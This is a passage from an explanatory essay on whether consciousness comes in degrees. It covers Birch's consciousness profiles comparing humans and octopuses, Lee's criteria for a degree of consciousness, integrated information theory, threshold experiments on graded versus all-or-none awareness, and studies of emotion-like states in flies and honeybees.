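These experiments measure abilities, and an animal might have some of them without any conscious experience. People with blindsight say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can use information from that part to guide their actions. An animal that makes fine visual distinctions may therefore have less visual experience than its behaviour suggests. Birch and colleagues call their example profiles conjectures and recommend combining several kinds of test.

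The table compares a human with an octopus, using the evidence that Birch and colleagues collect on octopuses and their relatives.

| Respect | Human | Octopus |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness (sight) | Sees colours | Sees no colours, but is sensitive to polarised light |
| Perceptual richness (touch) | Feels texture, pressure and temperature | Probably also tastes what its suckers touch |
| Evaluative richness | Constantly evaluates small changes in the body and surroundings | Plays with plastic bottles and has nerve cells that respond to harm, but nobody knows how finely it weighs good against bad |
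| Unity | Normally has one perspective | Has arms that work partly independently of the brain, and might have one perspective, two or even nine |
| Temporality | Remembers the past and imagines the future | Has a relative, the cuttlefish, that remembers what it ate, where and when, and eats less crab when it expects shrimp later |
| Selfhood | Knows that it is a subject of experiences | Has given no compelling evidence of recognising itself |

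If these conjectures are right, humans rank higher than octopuses in unity, selfhood and probably temporality, while octopuses may rank higher in touch. Birch and colleagues conclude that the question of which is more conscious "barely makes sense".

Some species can still be compared. Birch and colleagues divide richness of vision into how much an animal sees at once, how small a difference it can detect and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. They say a species that does better in all three has richer visual experiences overall. The same rule could apply to whole profiles, so that one creature would be more conscious than another if it ranked at least as high in every respect and higher in at least one. This would give a partial order, which leaves some pairs, such as the human and the octopus, unranked.

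The more respects a profile contains, the fewer pairs of animals can be ranked. Suppose there are *n* respects, with no ties, and that an animal's place in one is independent of its place in the others. The chance that one of two randomly chosen animals ranks higher in every respect is then 2 × (1/2)^*n*, or one in 16 for five respects and one in 512 for ten. Real respects may well go together, which would make more pairs comparable. Birch and colleagues suggest, for instance, that temporality may go with selfhood.

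They also say they chose five partly for practical reasons, since researchers could always divide the respects further. A finer division makes it harder for one species to come out ahead in everything. A human who clearly outranks a roundworm in the five broad respects might no longer do so if the list included every separate sense, because the worm might detect some chemical that humans can't. So when two species can't be ranked, that may be partly because of how researchers drew up the list.

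### Mass and fruit

In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee (2023) argues that the best-known objections to degrees of consciousness fail. One objection is that a creature either has a point of view or doesn't. Lee replies that even if this is so, creatures with a point of view could differ in how conscious they are, just as objects with mass differ in how much they have.

The objection also relies on a form of argument that can fail. A thing must exist to have mass, yet mass comes in degrees even though existence does not. Consciousness might likewise come in degrees even if something it requires does not. Lopez Lopez notes that the objection would be stronger if being conscious were the same as having a point of view. But some philosophers think that certain experiences have no subject, including states in which a person's sense of self dissolves, and others suggest that points of view might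 come in degrees.

Lee answers the ranking objection with the example of size. A watermelon is larger than an apple, which is larger than a blueberry. But a banana is longer and narrower than an apple, so there may be no answer to which is larger. Someone could compare their volumes, but the ordinary word "large" doesn't require this. Size still comes in degrees, even though some pairs of fruit can't be ranked by it.

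Consciousness could work the same way. A human and an octopus might be like the apple and the banana, while a human and a very simple animal might be like the watermelon and the blueberry. The ranking objection counts against a medical scale that gives every state one level, because such a scale puts all states in order, but it doesn't rule out one creature being more conscious than another.

### What would count as a degree of consciousness?

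These replies show that degrees of consciousness are possible, but not what they would be degrees of. Many quantities vary between minds, and most of them have no claim to be amounts of consciousness. Lee gives three criteria that a quantity must meet:

1. Threshold: a creature is conscious if it has some of the quantity and not conscious if it has none.
2. Difference: creatures that have different amounts of the quantity also differ in what it is like to be them.
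3. Similarity: the amounts correspond to a way in which experiences resemble one another, so that creatures with the same amount have something in common in how they feel.

Brain weight fails the threshold criterion because a dead brain still has weight but is not conscious. Intensity and emotional complexity also fail it, because the philosophical Vulcans that Chalmers imagines would be conscious without ever feeling happiness or suffering.

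The need for the similarity criterion is less obvious, but without it a measure could assign numbers to experiences at random. Suppose we sort all possible experiences randomly into a thousand groups, numbered from 1 to 1,000, and give zero to creatures that have no experience. This meets the first two criteria, because only conscious creatures have a number above zero, and creatures with different numbers have different experiences. But toothache, the smell of coffee and the sight of the sea could all be in group 600, and a creature with the number 600 is obviously not twice as conscious as one with the number 300.

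### Applying the criteria

The easiest theory to test is that every experience consists of atomic experiences, the smallest possible pieces of feeling. These might include a speck of red at one place in the visual field or a faint pressure on a fingertip. On this theory, the number of atomic experiences a creature has at one time is a good candidate for its degree of consciousness. The number is zero exactly when the creature feels nothing. Adding an atomic experience changes what the creature feels, and creatures with equal numbers are experiencing the same amount. A creature with 50,000 atomic experiences would be more conscious than one with 50.

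This count would even rank the human against the octopus. Each speck of colour the human sees would add one to the human's total, and each taste the octopus gets through its arms would add one to the octopus's. A reader of Carruthers's post proposed a similar measure, the number of bits of information a person is aware of. But it is uncertain whether experiences have smallest parts. A visual scene may seem to divide into specks, but it is hard to say what the smallest parts of a vague unease would be.

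Global workspace theory offers at least two candidates. One is how much content a creature's workspace holds at a time. If the theory is right, an empty workspace means no experience, and an animal that broadcasts a sound, a smell and a pain experiences more than one that broadcasts only the sound. This seems to meet all three criteria.

The other, less certain candidate is how widely the brain broadcasts a content. A sound that reaches only one other system may not be consciously heard, so the scale would have to start at the reach needed for consciousness. Above that point, it isn't clear that a wider reach makes any felt difference. If a sound reaches memory and speech in one animal, and memory, speech and planning in another, it might sound exactly the same to both. A defender of degrees would need evidence that the extra reach changes the experience itself and not just what the animal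 can do with it.

The two candidates are also measures of different things. A creature would be more conscious if its workspace held more content, while a single mental state would be more conscious if its content had greater reach. Carruthers's claim that every mental state is either conscious or not concerns only the comparison between states. He could therefore accept that a human broadcasts more than a bee, if the bee broadcasts anything, and still deny that the human's perceptions are more conscious than the bee's.

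### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory treats consciousness as a quantity more plainly than any other theory. That quantity, Φ (phi), measures how far a system's causal workings depend on its being a single whole. To calculate it, a researcher works out how the system's present state limits what its earlier and later states can be, then looks for the way of cutting the system into parts that changes those limits least. Φ is the amount of this constraint that is lost when the system is cut that way.

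If two switches are updated once a second and each keeps its own position, separating them changes nothing, and the pair has a Φ of zero. If each switch instead takes the position the other had a second earlier, separating them destroys part of what the pair does, and Φ is above zero. A brain has many more connections of this kind, and the theory implies that it can be far more conscious than the pair.

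According to the theory, if two systems overlap, only the one with more Φ is conscious, so a cluster of neurons inside a conscious brain can have some Φ without being conscious itself. Φ can therefore meet the threshold criterion only among systems that do not overlap with a larger or smaller system that has more Φ.

The philosopher Adam Pautz has raised a more serious problem, which concerns the difference and similarity criteria. He asks what is supposed to change in a creature's experience when its Φ rises. When a headache gets worse or a room gets brighter, the person experiencing it can tell what has increased. We know of no felt difference that corresponds in this way to a rise in Φ, and nobody can identify anything in experience that doubles when Φ doubles.

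A defender of the theory could reply that a system's causal structure determines what its experience is like, so systems with different amounts of Φ will normally have different experiences. That may satisfy the difference criterion. The similarity criterion requires more, because two systems with the same Φ could have very different structures. The defender would have to say how the experiences of two such systems are alike, beyond the fact that the systems have the same Φ. Until someone does, Φ may measure how integrated a system is without measuring how conscious it is.

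### Why Lee changed position

In 2020, Lee advised against talk of "degrees of sentience" because the phrase lacked a clear meaning. The three criteria are meant to give it one. In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Lee concludes that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and that most theories imply it does.

Even if most theories imply that consciousness comes in degrees, they may disagree about how conscious a particular animal is. A creature with a lot of information in its global workspace but low Φ would be highly conscious according to global workspace theory and barely conscious according to integrated information theory. A scientist who agreed with Lee would still need to know which theory was true before ranking a crow against a trout. The number of theories that imply degrees is also weak evidence that consciousness has them, since all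 of those theories could be wrong.

### What the word "conscious" allows

Some philosophers doubt that "more conscious" even makes sense when "conscious" means phenomenally conscious. Nobody would say that there is "more something it is like" to be a dog than to be a snail. Lee and Mankowitz reply that the comparison does make sense, because "conscious" sometimes works like "wet", and one thing can be wetter than another.

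Comparing "conscious" with "wet" helps explain why consciousness seems all-or-nothing. If one towel is wetter than another, the first must be wet, whereas Anna can be taller than Ben without being tall. "Conscious" works like "wet", so if a dog is more conscious than a snail, the dog must be conscious. The word "conscious" then marks only whether a creature has any consciousness, which is a yes-or-no matter, while "more conscious" compares amounts.

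Lee and Mankowitz also point out that anyone who thinks the comparison makes sense has to explain why careful philosophers find it meaningless, while anyone who thinks it is meaningless has to explain why consciousness researchers have spent so much effort trying to make it. Their argument removes one reason for refusing to ask whether a dog is more conscious than a snail. But being able to talk sensibly about a difference doesn't show that the difference is real, since people can also talk sensibly about one house being more haunted than another without there being any ghosts.

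### More conscious, or conscious of more?

A critic can accept all of Lee's points about mass, fruit and the three criteria and still reject the conclusion. All three criteria concern what it is like to be a creature, so a quantity could meet them by measuring how much the creature experiences, without measuring how conscious it is. The critic would say that a creature with 50,000 atomic experiences has more experiences than a creature with 50, but is not more conscious.

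This disagreement may be largely verbal. Both sides accept that one creature has 50,000 atomic experiences and the other has 50, and they differ only over whether to call the first more conscious. The disagreement would be more than verbal if the critic could say what consciousness is apart from a creature's experiences and why it doesn't come in degrees, or if the defender could find a case in which two creatures have the same experiences but one is more conscious of them.

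The dispute is more substantial when it concerns a single mental state. Lopez Lopez believes that mental states can be more or less conscious, and bases this view on attention. She first considers the simple argument that consciousness comes in degrees because it requires attention, which comes in degrees. She points out that this argument has the same form as the point-of-view objection but reaches the opposite conclusion, so at least one of them must fail. One thing can require another without varying with it, as electric light requires a switch but its brightness need not depend on the switch's size.

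A better argument would show that attention is part of what consciousness is. Lopez Lopez argues that the two are so closely linked that more attention typically brings more consciousness. She doesn't claim that they are the same thing, because some studies suggest that people can attend to things unconsciously.

She also describes the rival view that a person who pays more attention to something may experience it more vividly, but whatever the person experiences at all is fully conscious. The two views disagree about whether someone who only just hears a distant bell has a faint experience of the bell or a full experience of a faint bell.

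## Does feeling in humans appear gradually or all at once?

Experimenters cannot share a listener's experience, but they can play a barely audible sound hundreds of times and ask each time how well the listener heard it. If experience comes on gradually, listeners should often say that they half heard the sound. If it comes on all at once, they should nearly always say either that they heard it or that they heard nothing.

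Only humans can report what they experience. *Four-Dimensional Graded Consciousness* points out that other people can learn about someone's experience only from that person's testimony and behaviour, and a worm or an octopus gives no testimony. But *How can we measure awareness* (2015) notes that people may leave out vague experiences or be unable to describe them, usually answer after the experience is over, and can be biased. Leaving out vague experiences matters most here, because a person who counts them all as "nothing" will give all-or-none answers even if experience is graded.

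### Two clusters or a spread of middle ratings

Suppose a listener hears the same faint sound a hundred times, rates its audibility from 0 to 100 each time, and gives an average rating of 40. The ratings may all have been close to 40, which suggests a graded experience. Or fifty may have been 0 and fifty 80, which suggests that the listener either heard the sound or didn't. The average is the same in both cases, but the standard deviation is close to zero in the first and 40 in the second.

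The two views also predict different patterns of ratings as the sound gets louder. If experience is gradual, the ratings at each loudness should form a single cluster, and the cluster should move up the scale as the sound gets louder. If experience is all-or-none, listeners should miss nearly all the faintest sounds and hear nearly all the loudest, so their ratings should vary little at either extreme. Their ratings should vary most near the threshold, because there they should sometimes hear and sometimes miss the same sound.

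### Missed words and glimpsed shapes

The best-known all-or-none result comes from the "attentional blink". People who watch a rapid stream of items for two targets often miss the second if it comes within about half a second of the first. Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon*, asked people to rate the visibility of words shown during the blink. The scale had 21 positions, with labels only at the ends, according to the review *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*. Participants mostly did not use the middle of the scale. They either identified a word as well as they did outside the blink or did not detect it at all.

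Brain recordings from a 2005 experiment on the blink fit this pattern. In lecture slides on that experiment, Dehaene (2026) shows that seen and unseen words produced the same electrical responses at about 100 and 180 milliseconds. The responses suddenly diverged at around 270 milliseconds, and later waves were all-or-none.

Other experiments gave mixed results, and *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* brings several of them together. People who judged masked numbers, which another image makes hard to see, also gave ratings near the two ends of the scale. But people gave middle ratings when Sergent and Dehaene masked words instead of using the blink. *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink* (Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn, 2010) reported middle ratings with the blink too.

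Many of the graded results come from the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard published in 2004. According to *Seeing without Seeing*, they developed it by showing people triangles, circles and squares for 16 to 192 milliseconds and asking them how they would grade the clarity of what they saw. Every participant chose a scale with several points, and they largely agreed on four. The more clearly people said they saw a figure, the faster they answered and the more often they were right. The table paraphrases the descriptions of the four points in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*.

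| Step | What the person reports |
|---|---|
| No experience | No impression of the stimulus, so any answer is a guess |
| Brief glimpse | A feeling that something appeared, but nothing more specific |
| Almost clear experience | An ambiguous experience, with some aspects more vivid than others, and near certainty about the answer |
| Clear experience | An unambiguous experience and no doubt about the answer |

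Researchers have obtained middle ratings for masked shapes, moving dots and faint striped patterns, though not always with this scale. Overgaard, Rote and colleagues (2006) responded to Sergent and Dehaene in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous*. They compared different ways of collecting reports and argued that clarity varies continuously. The study of decision confidence found that a model containing only continuous quantities describes visibility ratings adequately. That is consistent with graded experience, but it doesn't rule out a sudden change that the ratings miss.

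The choice of scale may also affect the result. Labelling four steps encourages people to use all of them, while people with an unlabelled scale may not know what its middle positions mean and may stay near the ends. The four steps also combine how clear the experience was with how certain the person is of the answer. Someone who vividly saw a flash but had no idea what shape it was could fairly answer "brief glimpse", even though the flash itself didn't look faint.

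*Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* argues that current methods cannot distinguish graded awareness from all-or-none awareness of graded contents. A person who reports a brief glimpse may be dimly conscious of a shape, or fully conscious of having seen very little. *Do we need a theory-based assessment of consciousness* argues for the second view, that people are either fully aware of something or unaware of it and only the amount of content varies. Middle ratings of clarity therefore count against the claim that perception jumps from nothing to full clarity, but they don't refute Carruthers's claim that every mental state is either conscious or not, because he accepts that a conscious perception can be faint.

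### Does the answer depend on the task?

Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, propose that awareness is more graded when a task requires only simple features such as colour, and closer to all-or-none when it requires something more abstract, such as the meaning of a word. In one experiment with masked stimuli, awareness was more graded when people judged colour than when they judged number. The proposal would explain why words in the attentional blink and geometrical shapes gave such different results. It explains the masked words less well, because they produced middle ratings even though people had to grasp their meaning.

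According to a rival explanation, the partial awareness hypothesis, different parts of a stimulus can become conscious separately. A person may become aware of a word's colour but not its letters, or of some letters but not the meaning. Each part could appear suddenly, even though the person reports an intermediate experience of the whole word. *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures* presents evidence against this hypothesis. Figures that people experienced only weakly still influenced how they perceived real lines. Unless something else explains the effect, people experienced a whole figure unclearly rather than some fragments clearly.

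Kumar and Srinivasan (2026) examine the role of attention in this dispute in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*. They tested 33 volunteers in their first experiment and analysed data from 25. On each trial, a photograph appeared for a tenth of a second behind a ring of six letters. Participants first said whether the letters included an X or an N. They then said whether the scene was indoors or outdoors and rated its clarity on a four-step scale. The letter task was easy when the other letters were all Os and hard when they were a mixture. The photographs had eight levels of contrast, from 3 to 24 per cent.

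For each participant, Kumar and Srinivasan fitted a curve to the average clarity rating at each contrast *x*:

*f*(*x*) = *a* + (*b* − *a*) / (1 + e^((*c* − *x*)/*d*))

Here *a* is the lowest level of the curve, *b* is the highest, *c* is the contrast at which ratings are halfway between them, and *d* describes how gradually ratings rise. The researchers interpret a larger *d*, which means a gentler slope, as more graded awareness. The average *d* was 0.029 with the hard letter task and 0.018 with the easy one. Ratings therefore rise from a quarter to three quarters of the way up the curve over about 6.4 percentage points of contrast during the hard task and 4.0 during the easy one. A second experiment, which added visual noise instead of varying contrast, also found gentler slopes with the harder task.

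These slopes describe average ratings, which can rise gently even if each scene is either fully visible or invisible, as long as the contrast needed to see it varies a lot from trial to trial. The accuracy results are partial evidence against this explanation. If the contrast needed had varied more during the hard letter task, the accuracy curve should also have become gentler, but its *d* was 0.012 with both tasks. The experiment gives some support to the idea that attention affects how graded awareness is, but it would be more convincing if individual ratings filled the middle of the scale.

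### A vowel at the threshold of hearing

Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021), in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, examined variation between trials as well as averages. Twenty adults heard French vowels in continuous noise at five levels of loudness around the threshold, and some trials contained only noise. Each level occurred 160 times. Scalp electrodes recorded the participants' brain activity, and after every trial they identified the vowel and rated its audibility on an 11-point scale.

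Near the threshold, the ratings formed two clusters, one around zero and one above the middle of the scale. Ratings varied more at these levels than for fainter or louder sounds, and all 20 participants showed this pattern, which the all-or-none view predicts. But participants were told to use the left half of the scale when they doubted that there was a vowel and the right half when they were certain, so the gap between the clusters could partly reflect a jump from doubt to certainty.

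The brain recordings are harder to explain that way. Until about 250 milliseconds after the vowel began, a model with a single cluster of brain responses at each loudness fitted best. From 250 to 700 milliseconds, a model with two clusters fitted better. Between 300 and 400 milliseconds, louder vowels produced more activity when people heard them, but not when they missed them. Using the two-cluster model and none of the participants' answers, the researchers could predict fairly well which vowels a person would report hearing.

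Having to answer might have caused the split, since the choice between "heard" and "not heard" is all-or-none. So the same people also listened to the sounds without having to report them. Between sounds they did unrelated tasks, and they were occasionally asked what was on their mind. The split remained, and activity between 250 and 700 milliseconds also predicted whether people would say they had been thinking of the sound, which they did in 19 per cent of their answers. The result held for seven new participants who never did the reporting task and for five who heard pure tones instead of vowels.

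A large brain wave called the P300, which many researchers had treated as a sign of consciousness, disappeared when people did not have to report anything. Sergent and colleagues conclude that it reflects decision-making. Their experiment remains the best evidence here that a sound becomes conscious suddenly. But in the two-cluster model, activity in the "heard" cluster still rises with loudness, so hearing could begin at a threshold and vary in degree above it.

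### The search for sudden ignition

Global workspace theory explains the split by "ignition", in which brain areas that exchange signals reinforce one another, so that a signal either spreads through the whole network or dies away. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested this account against integrated information theory. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and neutral teams collected the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

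Workspace theorists predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, since both events change what a person experiences. Electrodes inside patients' brains recorded activity at 123 of 655 prefrontal sites when pictures appeared, but none of these sites showed the predicted pair of bursts. The method could detect such pairs, because it found ten in visual areas. The sustained synchrony that integrated information theory predicted at the back of the brain did not appear either, which is a serious difficulty for that theory.

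Every picture was easy to see, so this experiment did not test whether awareness is graded, but it is relevant to explaining all-or-none results. If people can start experiencing a blank screen without a prefrontal burst, then not every change in experience needs one, and such a burst is a less reliable sign that an experience has begun. Workspace theorists can reply that people may not have noticed the picture's disappearance. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which covers experiments in monkeys and mice, adopts this reasoning and says workspace theory makes no strong prediction about what happens when a stimulus ends. That protects the theory but also makes it harder to test. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the 2025 results reveal as much about the limits of the measurements as about the theories.

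### Can an emotion go unfelt?

All these experiments concern sights and sounds, which may have hardly any valence. In 2005 Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger tested whether people could have a good or bad reaction without feeling it. *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* describes their design. Participants said whether a neutral face was male or female. Just before it appeared, a happy, angry or neutral face flashed on the screen too briefly for them to notice. They also rated their mood and could have a drink. Among people who had said they were very thirsty, those exposed to happy faces drank more than those exposed to angry ones, but neither group's mood ratings changed. The researchers concluded that the faces had caused an emotional reaction that people did not feel.

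Mood ratings may have missed a change. According to the title of the paper on subliminal words, hidden pleasant and unpleasant words changed how potent people's mood was but not how good or bad it was. A scale that measures only pleasantness would miss this change. People might also have had a slight feeling and rated it as no change, just as a listener might report hearing nothing when a sound is very faint.

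Another interpretation, from Zhang and Winkielman (2026) in *How do Faces Influence Behavior*, is that the happy faces may have made the drink itself seem better without changing anyone's mood. People exposed to those faces also rated the drink more favourably. If so, the drinkers had a positive conscious experience about the drink, which removes the clearest reason for calling the whole reaction unfelt. One of the two researchers also helped run the original study.

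The argument also requires that people did not see the faces. Zhang and Winkielman accept that strong claims about unconscious emotion need careful checks and replication. *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words* reports two later experiments in which emotional faces again shifted how much people consumed, with no significant difference between hidden and visible faces. This supports an effect of faces on drinking, but it doesn't show that the effect bypasses feeling, because the visible faces could have worked through the same conscious liking for the drink.

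Other evidence fits better with an unfelt reaction. Zhang and Winkielman describe a study in which researchers electrically stimulated the amygdala, a brain structure that helps organise responses to threat. Eight participants showed bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat, but only one reported fear. In another study, encouraging people to use their feelings to detect briefly flashed faces did not improve their performance. If the faces had caused slight feelings that people could notice but didn't bother to report, paying attention to those feelings should have helped.

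The dispute is partly about what "emotion" means. Some psychologists define emotion as something felt, so for them an unfelt emotion is a contradiction. Many neuroscientists use the word for any process that sorts things into good and bad for an organism and prepares a suitable response. Both groups can agree that people's hearts sometimes race, or people drink more, without their reporting a feeling. If that is right, the strength of an emotional response is a poor guide to the strength of a feeling even in humans, and it is a worse guide in a starving worm.

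### Ratings near the pain threshold

The pain threshold does not mark where feeling begins, even though pain would seem a better test than drinking because people can say directly how much something hurts. The threshold is the lowest intensity at which a person calls a stimulus painful, and someone who touches a plate just below that temperature still feels heat. As the plate warms, the experience changes from warm to hot and then to painful.

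Pain ratings that rise gradually from zero would therefore show only that an experience can become unpleasant by degrees. The experience itself might still begin all at once. Ratings that fall into two clusters would also be ambiguous, because people have to decide when "hot" becomes "painful", and some may simply switch words at a certain point. An experiment closer to the vowel one would repeat a heat pulse so slight that people sometimes feel nothing, and have them rate separately how warm and how unpleasant it felt.

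### From conscious states to conscious creatures

These experiments compare the presence and absence of one experience in a person who is conscious throughout. A participant who misses a vowel still hears the noise and sees the screen. The experiments are about how a mental state becomes conscious, whereas the question about worms and octopuses is whether the whole animal is conscious, and to what degree.

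Whether human perceptions become conscious gradually or all at once is a separate question from how consciousness varies between species. A human might be more conscious than a bee even if every perception becomes conscious all at once. And if human perceptions become conscious gradually, there could still be a sharp line between animals that have some experience and animals that have none.

The experiments are more directly relevant to Carruthers's argument about animals, which starts from the premise that human perception is all-or-none. The vowel experiment supports that premise, but the middle ratings and the missing prefrontal bursts are evidence against applying it to every perception.

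Even a very clean split between "heard" and "not heard" would not show that borderline experiences are impossible. Two clusters of ratings mean that intermediate cases are rare, but a few ratings can still fall between them.

Researchers have reported similar sharp changes in brain activity in infants and monkeys, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on speech. But they can link the pattern to experience only because adult humans have told them which sounds they heard. Studying people as they fall asleep or go under an anaesthetic would bear more directly on whether feeling in a whole creature comes and goes gradually or all at once, because a person's consciousness as a whole may then disappear. People undergoing those changes are the least able to report on them at the time, and what they say afterwards depends on memory.

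## How simple can an emotion be?

A human emotion usually has many parts. The woman's grief includes the memories, the dread of her brother's birthday, the doubts about herself, heaviness and slowness in her body, and an understanding that death is permanent. It is hard to believe that an insect has an emotion with all of these parts, but some of them may be optional.

An emotion doesn't have to involve an understanding of death, since a toddler who has no idea what death is can be distressed when their mother leaves the room. It may not require a sense of self either. Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, distinguish a "subjective emotion", in which people are aware that they are the ones who are sad, from a conscious emotion, which may be a raw feeling with no sense of self. Memory and anticipation also seem optional, since a sudden bang can frighten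 someone who was expecting nothing.

It is less clear whether an emotion can exist without an object. Paul and colleagues note that emotions start quickly, pass quickly and have a specific target, while moods come on slowly and are diffuse. Someone who wakes up anxious about nothing in particular is in a mood, and grief that was no longer about the brother might be only a low mood. Valence is even harder to remove, because a state that was neither good nor bad for the woman would hardly be grief.

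Researchers have long disagreed about whether emotion depends on the body's reactions. William James argued in 1884 that we feel afraid because we run from the bear, rather than the other way around. If James was right, someone with no racing heart and no urge to run would feel no fear. Many later researchers treat the racing heart as an effect of fear, in which case fear could occur without it.

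Researchers disagree most about whether an emotion needs to feel like anything. Paul and colleagues mention a survey that considered 92 definitions of emotion and nine statements doubting that a definition was possible. Adolphs and Anderson (2018) complain in *Rediscovering Emotion in the Brain* that people typically conflate emotions with feelings, although scientists have no good criteria for studying conscious experience in animals. If every emotion is conscious, the simplest emotion is a simple feeling. Otherwise, an animal could have an emotion without feeling anything, and evidence of emotion in a fly would not be evidence of feeling.

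### The building blocks of an emotion state

*A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014) defines an emotion as a state of the central nervous system that certain stimuli trigger and that causes several effects at once, such as flight, a faster heartbeat and closer attention. A conscious feeling is one of these effects in humans, but in other animals the state may cause a different kind of experience, or none.

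They ask whether a fly has states with the general features that fear, anger and joy share, not whether it has fear itself. They call these features "emotion primitives", or building blocks. The table lists the four main ones. The human example and some of the fly results come from Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions?*, an article about an experiment from Anderson's laboratory.

| Building block | What it means | A person who hears gunfire | Fruit flies under a moving shadow |
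|---|---|---|---|
| Scalability | The state can be weaker or stronger | Ten shots are more frightening than one | More shadows made the flies move faster and hop more |
| Valence | The state is positive or negative, and opposite states cause opposite behaviour | The sound is unpleasant | The flies left their food |
| Persistence | The state outlasts whatever caused it | The person is on edge for minutes | The flies stayed away from the food for several seconds after the shadow had passed |
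| Generalisation | The state affects behaviour in other situations | The person stops eating lunch | The shadow disrupted feeding as well as walking |

Scalability can involve a change in the type of behavior as well as its intensity. For example, an octopus camouflages itself when a threat is some way off, but squirts ink and jets away when the threat gets close. Strength and persistence can also vary independently. *Examining affective structure in chickens*, which describes a test of the same four features in birds, points out that one unpleasant event may have a mild but lasting effect and another a powerful but brief one.

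The features are meant to separate emotion states from reflexes. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg kicks once and the patient's next decision is unaffected. But most of the features come in degrees, and an animal can have some without others. The roundworm's escape from a laser is scalable, since a stronger pulse makes the worm react sooner, but the escape lasts only seconds. Anderson and Adolphs report that the same species also has persistent states. After researchers briefly activated certain neurons with light, worms kept roaming instead of staying in one place. So the worm has at least some of the features, but the list doesn't specify how many an animal needs to have an emotion.

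A list of features also cannot show that a single state lies behind them. Anderson and Adolphs propose a test for this, based on the daily clock of the fruit fly. When researchers altered a gene in the clock itself, many daily rhythms in the fly's body changed together, but when they altered a gene that controlled just one rhythm, only that rhythm changed. Disturbing a central emotion state should likewise alter several behaviours together. Something similar happened in one experiment on male flies, where switching a small cluster of neurons on or off made several kinds of aggressive behaviour rise or fall together.

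### Flies under a shadow

*Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus Express a Persistent State* (Gibson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment in the last column of the table. The researchers confined flies in an arena and repeatedly passed a dark paddle overhead, casting a shadow like a predator's, while software tracked the flies' movements. The flies ran, hopped and occasionally froze. Flies driven off food took longer to return after more shadows.

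Gibson and colleagues could reproduce these results with a mathematical model called a leaky integrator, which works like a bucket with a hole. Each shadow pours something in, and the contents steadily leak out. Suppose each shadow adds one unit, half of the contents leak away every seven seconds, and the shadows come seven seconds apart. Just after shadow number *n*, the bucket holds

*x* = 2 − (1/2)^(*n* − 1)

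units, which is 1 after the first shadow, 1.5 after the second and nearly 2 after many. If a fly returns to its food once the level falls to half a unit, it stays away for

*t* = 7 × log₂(2*x*)

seconds. That is 7 seconds after one shadow, about 11 after two and nearly 14 after many. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

The model can explain the flies' behaviour without feeling. A single quantity that builds up and drains away can produce a graded and persistent response, and if that quantity makes the fly run whether or not it is eating, the response generalises as well. A fly could therefore pass all four tests without feeling anything. This does not show that the flies feel nothing, because a similar model might describe how long a frightened person stays away from a window. Gibson told Caltech that the work could not establish whether flies have feelings.

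Other studies complicate the comparison with fear. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* reports that flies walking slowly when a threat appears are more likely to freeze than to flee, so the choice may depend partly on how fast the fly is moving. *Serotonin distinctly controls behavioral states in restrained and freely moving Drosophila* traces the immobility of restrained flies to serotonin cells in the ventral nerve cord, roughly the fly's spinal cord. At least one defensive behaviour therefore depends on cells outside the brain.

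Flies also react oddly to real predators. In *Drosophila increase exploration after visually detecting predators*, de la Flor, Chen and colleagues (2017) put a caged jumping spider or mantis in the middle of an arena. The flies kept away from the cage, even though they came from laboratory stocks that had not met a predator for decades. But seeing a predator made them explore more, whereas signs of a predator often make other animals explore less. This suggests that any internal state behind the flies' behavior differs from fear in mammals, but it is not evidence against such a state.

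*Altered reactivity to threatening stimuli in Drosophila models of Parkinson's disease* uses a newer version of the shadow test, with 13 flies in separate tunnels so that they cannot react to each other. Each session includes 40 two-second shadows at irregular intervals, so the flies cannot learn when to expect one. Tests like this can show more precisely what changes inside a threatened fly, but they still measure movement.

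### Shaken honeybees

Anxious people tend to expect bad outcomes and to read ambiguous information as threatening. Researchers have found similar "pessimistic" judgements in rats, sheep, dogs and starlings that are stressed or kept in poor conditions. In *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases*, Bateson, Desire and colleagues (2011) tested honeybees for the same bias.

Researchers strapped honeybees into small harnesses and trained them with mixtures of two odours. A mixture of one part to nine came with sugar solution, and the reverse mixture came with bitter quinine or, for some bees, weaker sugar. After six trials with each, the bees tended to extend their mouthparts to the first mixture but not to the second. The researchers then shook about half of the bees on a laboratory mixer for 60 seconds to imitate a predator breaking into the hive. Within five minutes, they began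 testing 78 shaken and 69 unshaken bees with the two familiar mixtures and three in between, without sugar or quinine.

The shaken bees were less likely to extend their mouthparts to the "bad" mixture and to the new mixture most like it. They responded to the "good" mixture as often as the other bees did, so they had not simply lost their appetite or sense of smell. In a separate group of bees, shaking cut the dopamine in their blood by about half and the serotonin by about two thirds.

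These results are weaker evidence of pessimism than the paper's title suggests. The effect was greatest for an unambiguous odour that the bees had already learned to reject, so holding back from it was the correct response. Bateson and colleagues explain that the task was hard and that some bees still confused the two mixtures after training, and they interpret the change as a greater expectation of punishment. But the shaken bees might equally have become better at telling bad from good. The changes in dopamine and serotonin could have acted directly on the circuits that store odour memories, a mechanism that Bateson and colleagues themselves suggest and that would work the same way whether or not the bee feels anything.

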